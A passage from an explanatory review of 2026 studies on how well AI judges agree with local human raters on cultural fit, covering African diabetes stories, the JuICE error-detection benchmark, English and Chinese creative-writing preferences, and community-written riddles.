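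To check whether using generated pictures affected the results, Lee and colleagues repeated the study with 60 real photographs. The correlation between the pools was 0.06, the same as for the generated versions of those 60 pictures. The judges still leaned towards Chinese raters on the Chinese pictures, but the lean fell from 0.44 to 0.18 points, so it might be much smaller for real photographs than the main study found.

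### Stories for five African communities

Judges can also agree with one group of raters and not another when each group scores different items. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that judges' agreement with raters differed greatly between communities in Africa, including two in the same country. They used AI models to create 199 short illustrated stories about living with type 2 diabetes, about 40 set in each of five communities. The stories for the Xichangana community in Mozambique were in Portuguese, and the others were in English.

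Nineteen people scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted its culture. Five AI judges (GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) scored the same stories with the same instructions.

In the table, agreement between raters is an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if two people always give the same score. The fifth column is the average of the five judges' correlations divided by the square root of the reliability of the raters' average score. The last column shows the range across the five judges.

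| Community | Raters | ICC between raters | Judges' correlation with raters | Average, corrected for rater noise | Judge's score minus raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.91 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.76 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.57 | +36 to +45 |
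| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.36 | −1 to +15 |

AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves as well as Luo raters did, but the judges matched the Luo raters far better, with an average correlation of 0.87 against 0.31. Noise in the human ratings explains little of this gap. The AmaXhosa average is noisier because it comes from only two raters rather than six, which gives it a reliability of 0.77 against 0.91 for the Luo average. If the judges had understood AmaXhosa taste as well as Luo taste, that extra noise would have lowered their average correlation only to about 0.80.

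Chance in the choice of stories probably isn't the explanation either. With 40 stories, a correlation of 0.31 could come from a true value between about 0 and 0.57, while the range for the Luo figure is 0.76 to 0.93. Stories of very similar quality can also lower a correlation, but they would have lowered the agreement between the AmaXhosa raters too.

The choice of raters is a bigger worry because both AmaXhosa raters were women between 25 and 29, and the ICC of 0.63 comes from that pair alone. They may share opinions that an older AmaXhosa man would not. A third and fourth rater could show whether the judges had missed something about AmaXhosa culture or only about these two women.

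The raters and judges also marked the passages that influenced their scores, such as names, foods and forms of address. When judges marked a passage in a Luo story, raters had marked a passage of the same type 64% of the time, compared with 31% for AmaXhosa stories. Part of that difference comes from the number of raters, since six people together mark more passages than two do.

The judges' average correlation was 0.87 with Luo raters and 0.55 with Kikuyu raters. Both groups live in Kenya and read the stories in English, so neither the country nor the language of the stories can explain the gap.

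### Scores 40 points too high

The Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the judges gave them between 60 and 69. According to the scoring instructions, a score in the twenties means that a story has some cultural details but uses them weakly, and a score in the sixties means that it includes most of them in a meaningful way. The raters' scores had a standard deviation of 4.5, so 60 is nearly eight standard deviations above their average.

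One rater complained that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian, with verb forms that Mozambicans seldom use. Another objected to a patient wearing a hat during a hospital consultation, which would be disrespectful. Others found no recognizable cultural details in some stories. The judges either missed such problems or gave them little weight.

The Xichangana stories differed from the rest in language as well as setting, and their raters may also have been stricter. Ochieng and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scores as a measure of how hard each culture is for AI. Because the study had no American raters, it also can't show whether AI judges agree less with these raters than with Americans.

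Local raters' scores for ten stories would have been enough to reveal an error this large and uniform, though. A developer could correct the average by subtracting 40 points, but that would not help the judge tell better Xichangana stories from worse ones. Its scores for those stories had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.51 with the raters' scores.

### Errors that local readers notice

Judges may give generous scores partly because they miss errors. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, tests this by having judges mark the cultural and linguistic errors in a text. It has 1,050 responses to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each response is in English or the country's main language.

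Two people from the country in question and two AI models marked the errors in each response. Each person then checked the errors that the models and the other person had found. The dataset kept only the 7,470 errors that every checker accepted. Forty-four native speakers took part.

Many of the errors are hard to look up. One Indonesian story described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but in Java a sudden smell of jasmine suggests death or a spirit nearby. A text about South Korea mentioned modern bakeries that put black garlic in chocolate truffles. An automatic check against a list of cultural facts accepted this because Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but Korean readers marked it as wrong.

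The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were errors in the dataset. Because AI models had helped find the errors, the researchers also scored the judges on only the errors that people had found first. No judge found more than 48% of these.

Part of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the task, since two people rarely mark exactly the same passage. When Ochieng and colleagues compared pairs of raters from the same African community, the average F1 for the passages the raters marked was 0.42. The two studies defined passages and matches differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that no judge could get near 1.

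The six best judges found 36% to 72% of straightforward language mistakes, such as grammatical errors and mistranslated words, but only 19% to 31% of cases where the text left out essential cultural context. An omission leaves nothing in the text to mark, so a judge can notice it only by knowing what a local reader would expect. Subtle cultural and linguistic errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% for GPT-5.1, the two AI models that helped build the dataset.

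Explaining the types of error helped only slightly. With definitions of each type and several worked examples, the open model Gemma 4 found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but it also raised more false alarms, and its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Examples of surface errors alone made its performance slightly worse. These examples included the faulty passages and their mistakes, so they gave the judge more to learn from than the bare scores in VOIR DIRE.

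The researchers advise against ranking countries by the judges' scores on *JuICE*. The Bengali responses contained 1,734 errors, compared with 661 in the American ones. A much larger share of the Bengali errors were language mistakes, which judges find more easily, so a judge might do better on the Bengali texts without knowing more about Bangladesh than about the United States.

### Creative writing in English and Chinese

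Judges and raters can disagree about which response is better written even when neither contains an obvious mistake. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 preference pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, including poems, advertisements, fiction and speeches. They removed responses that contained factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes, or that didn't follow the prompt. Three annotators scored each remaining response for creativity and style, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two annotators preferred the same response and the scores differed by at least a point.

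Fourteen AI judges chose the response that annotators preferred 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The highest score was 68.7%, by ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in English. OpenAI's o3 scored only 42.0% in Chinese, too far below 50% to be explained by chance with 600 pairs. It apparently penalized some of the qualities that the Chinese annotators valued.

Averaged across the 14 judges, the published figures are about 55.5% in English and 52.0% in Chinese, and 12 judges did better in English. This is weak evidence of a language gap. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 5 points for any one judge, and the judges' results aren't independent because they all read the same pairs. Ying and colleagues also found no consistent pattern across models.

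The English and Chinese halves of the dataset also have different prompts and different annotators, with four annotators for English and seven for Chinese. The English annotators had native or near-native fluency but did not necessarily live in the United States. Even a large gap between the halves could therefore have several causes besides country.

The paper's most prominent figure, 81.8% accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring, is one model's result in English. The same model reached 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two of its kind reached 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The paper's results for ordinary reward models call for some caution, because two quite different models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably due to a copying error. The result for AI judges doesn't depend on those scores.

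### When a local person writes the answer first

A question with a known answer is much easier for an AI judge, even when it is about an unfamiliar culture. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 167 volunteers to write riddles in their own languages about their own communities. They collected 6,191 riddles from 62 communities in 45 countries, each with a short reference answer that another native speaker had checked. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), because Germans write the day before the month and 9 November is the date of several turning points in their history.

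Solving the riddles takes detailed local knowledge. The best model answered 79.4% of them correctly, but no model got more than 22% right for the Lumasaba community in Uganda or the Mongondow community in Indonesia. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap between these and communities with widely used languages, so most of the difficulty did not come from reading the language.

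Judging an answer requires much less local knowledge than producing one. The judge only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing as the reference answer. A model with no knowledge of *Schicksalstag* can still recognize that "day of destiny" matches and "Unity Day" doesn't. The riddle's author has already supplied the local knowledge, whereas a judge assessing a Chinese meal in VOIR DIRE or a Xichangana story has to supply its own.

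Nguyen and colleagues still relied mostly on native speakers, who labeled 68,067 distinct answers covering 59% of the 170,520 model responses. Fixed rules and two AI judges, which the researchers had compared with human labels, scored most of the rest. People were necessary because a simple check for identical wording rejected many valid answers and changed the models' ranking.

Agreement on riddles can't show whether a judge shares a community's taste, because the writers aimed for questions with exactly one correct answer. The job-offer example has no such answer. However, developers can turn some matters of taste into rules that a judge can check. A Mozambican panel could write down that patients take their hats off in a consultation, and a judge could then check whether an output follows that rule. It would be harder to write a rule for the problem that an AmaXhosa rater described as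 "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".
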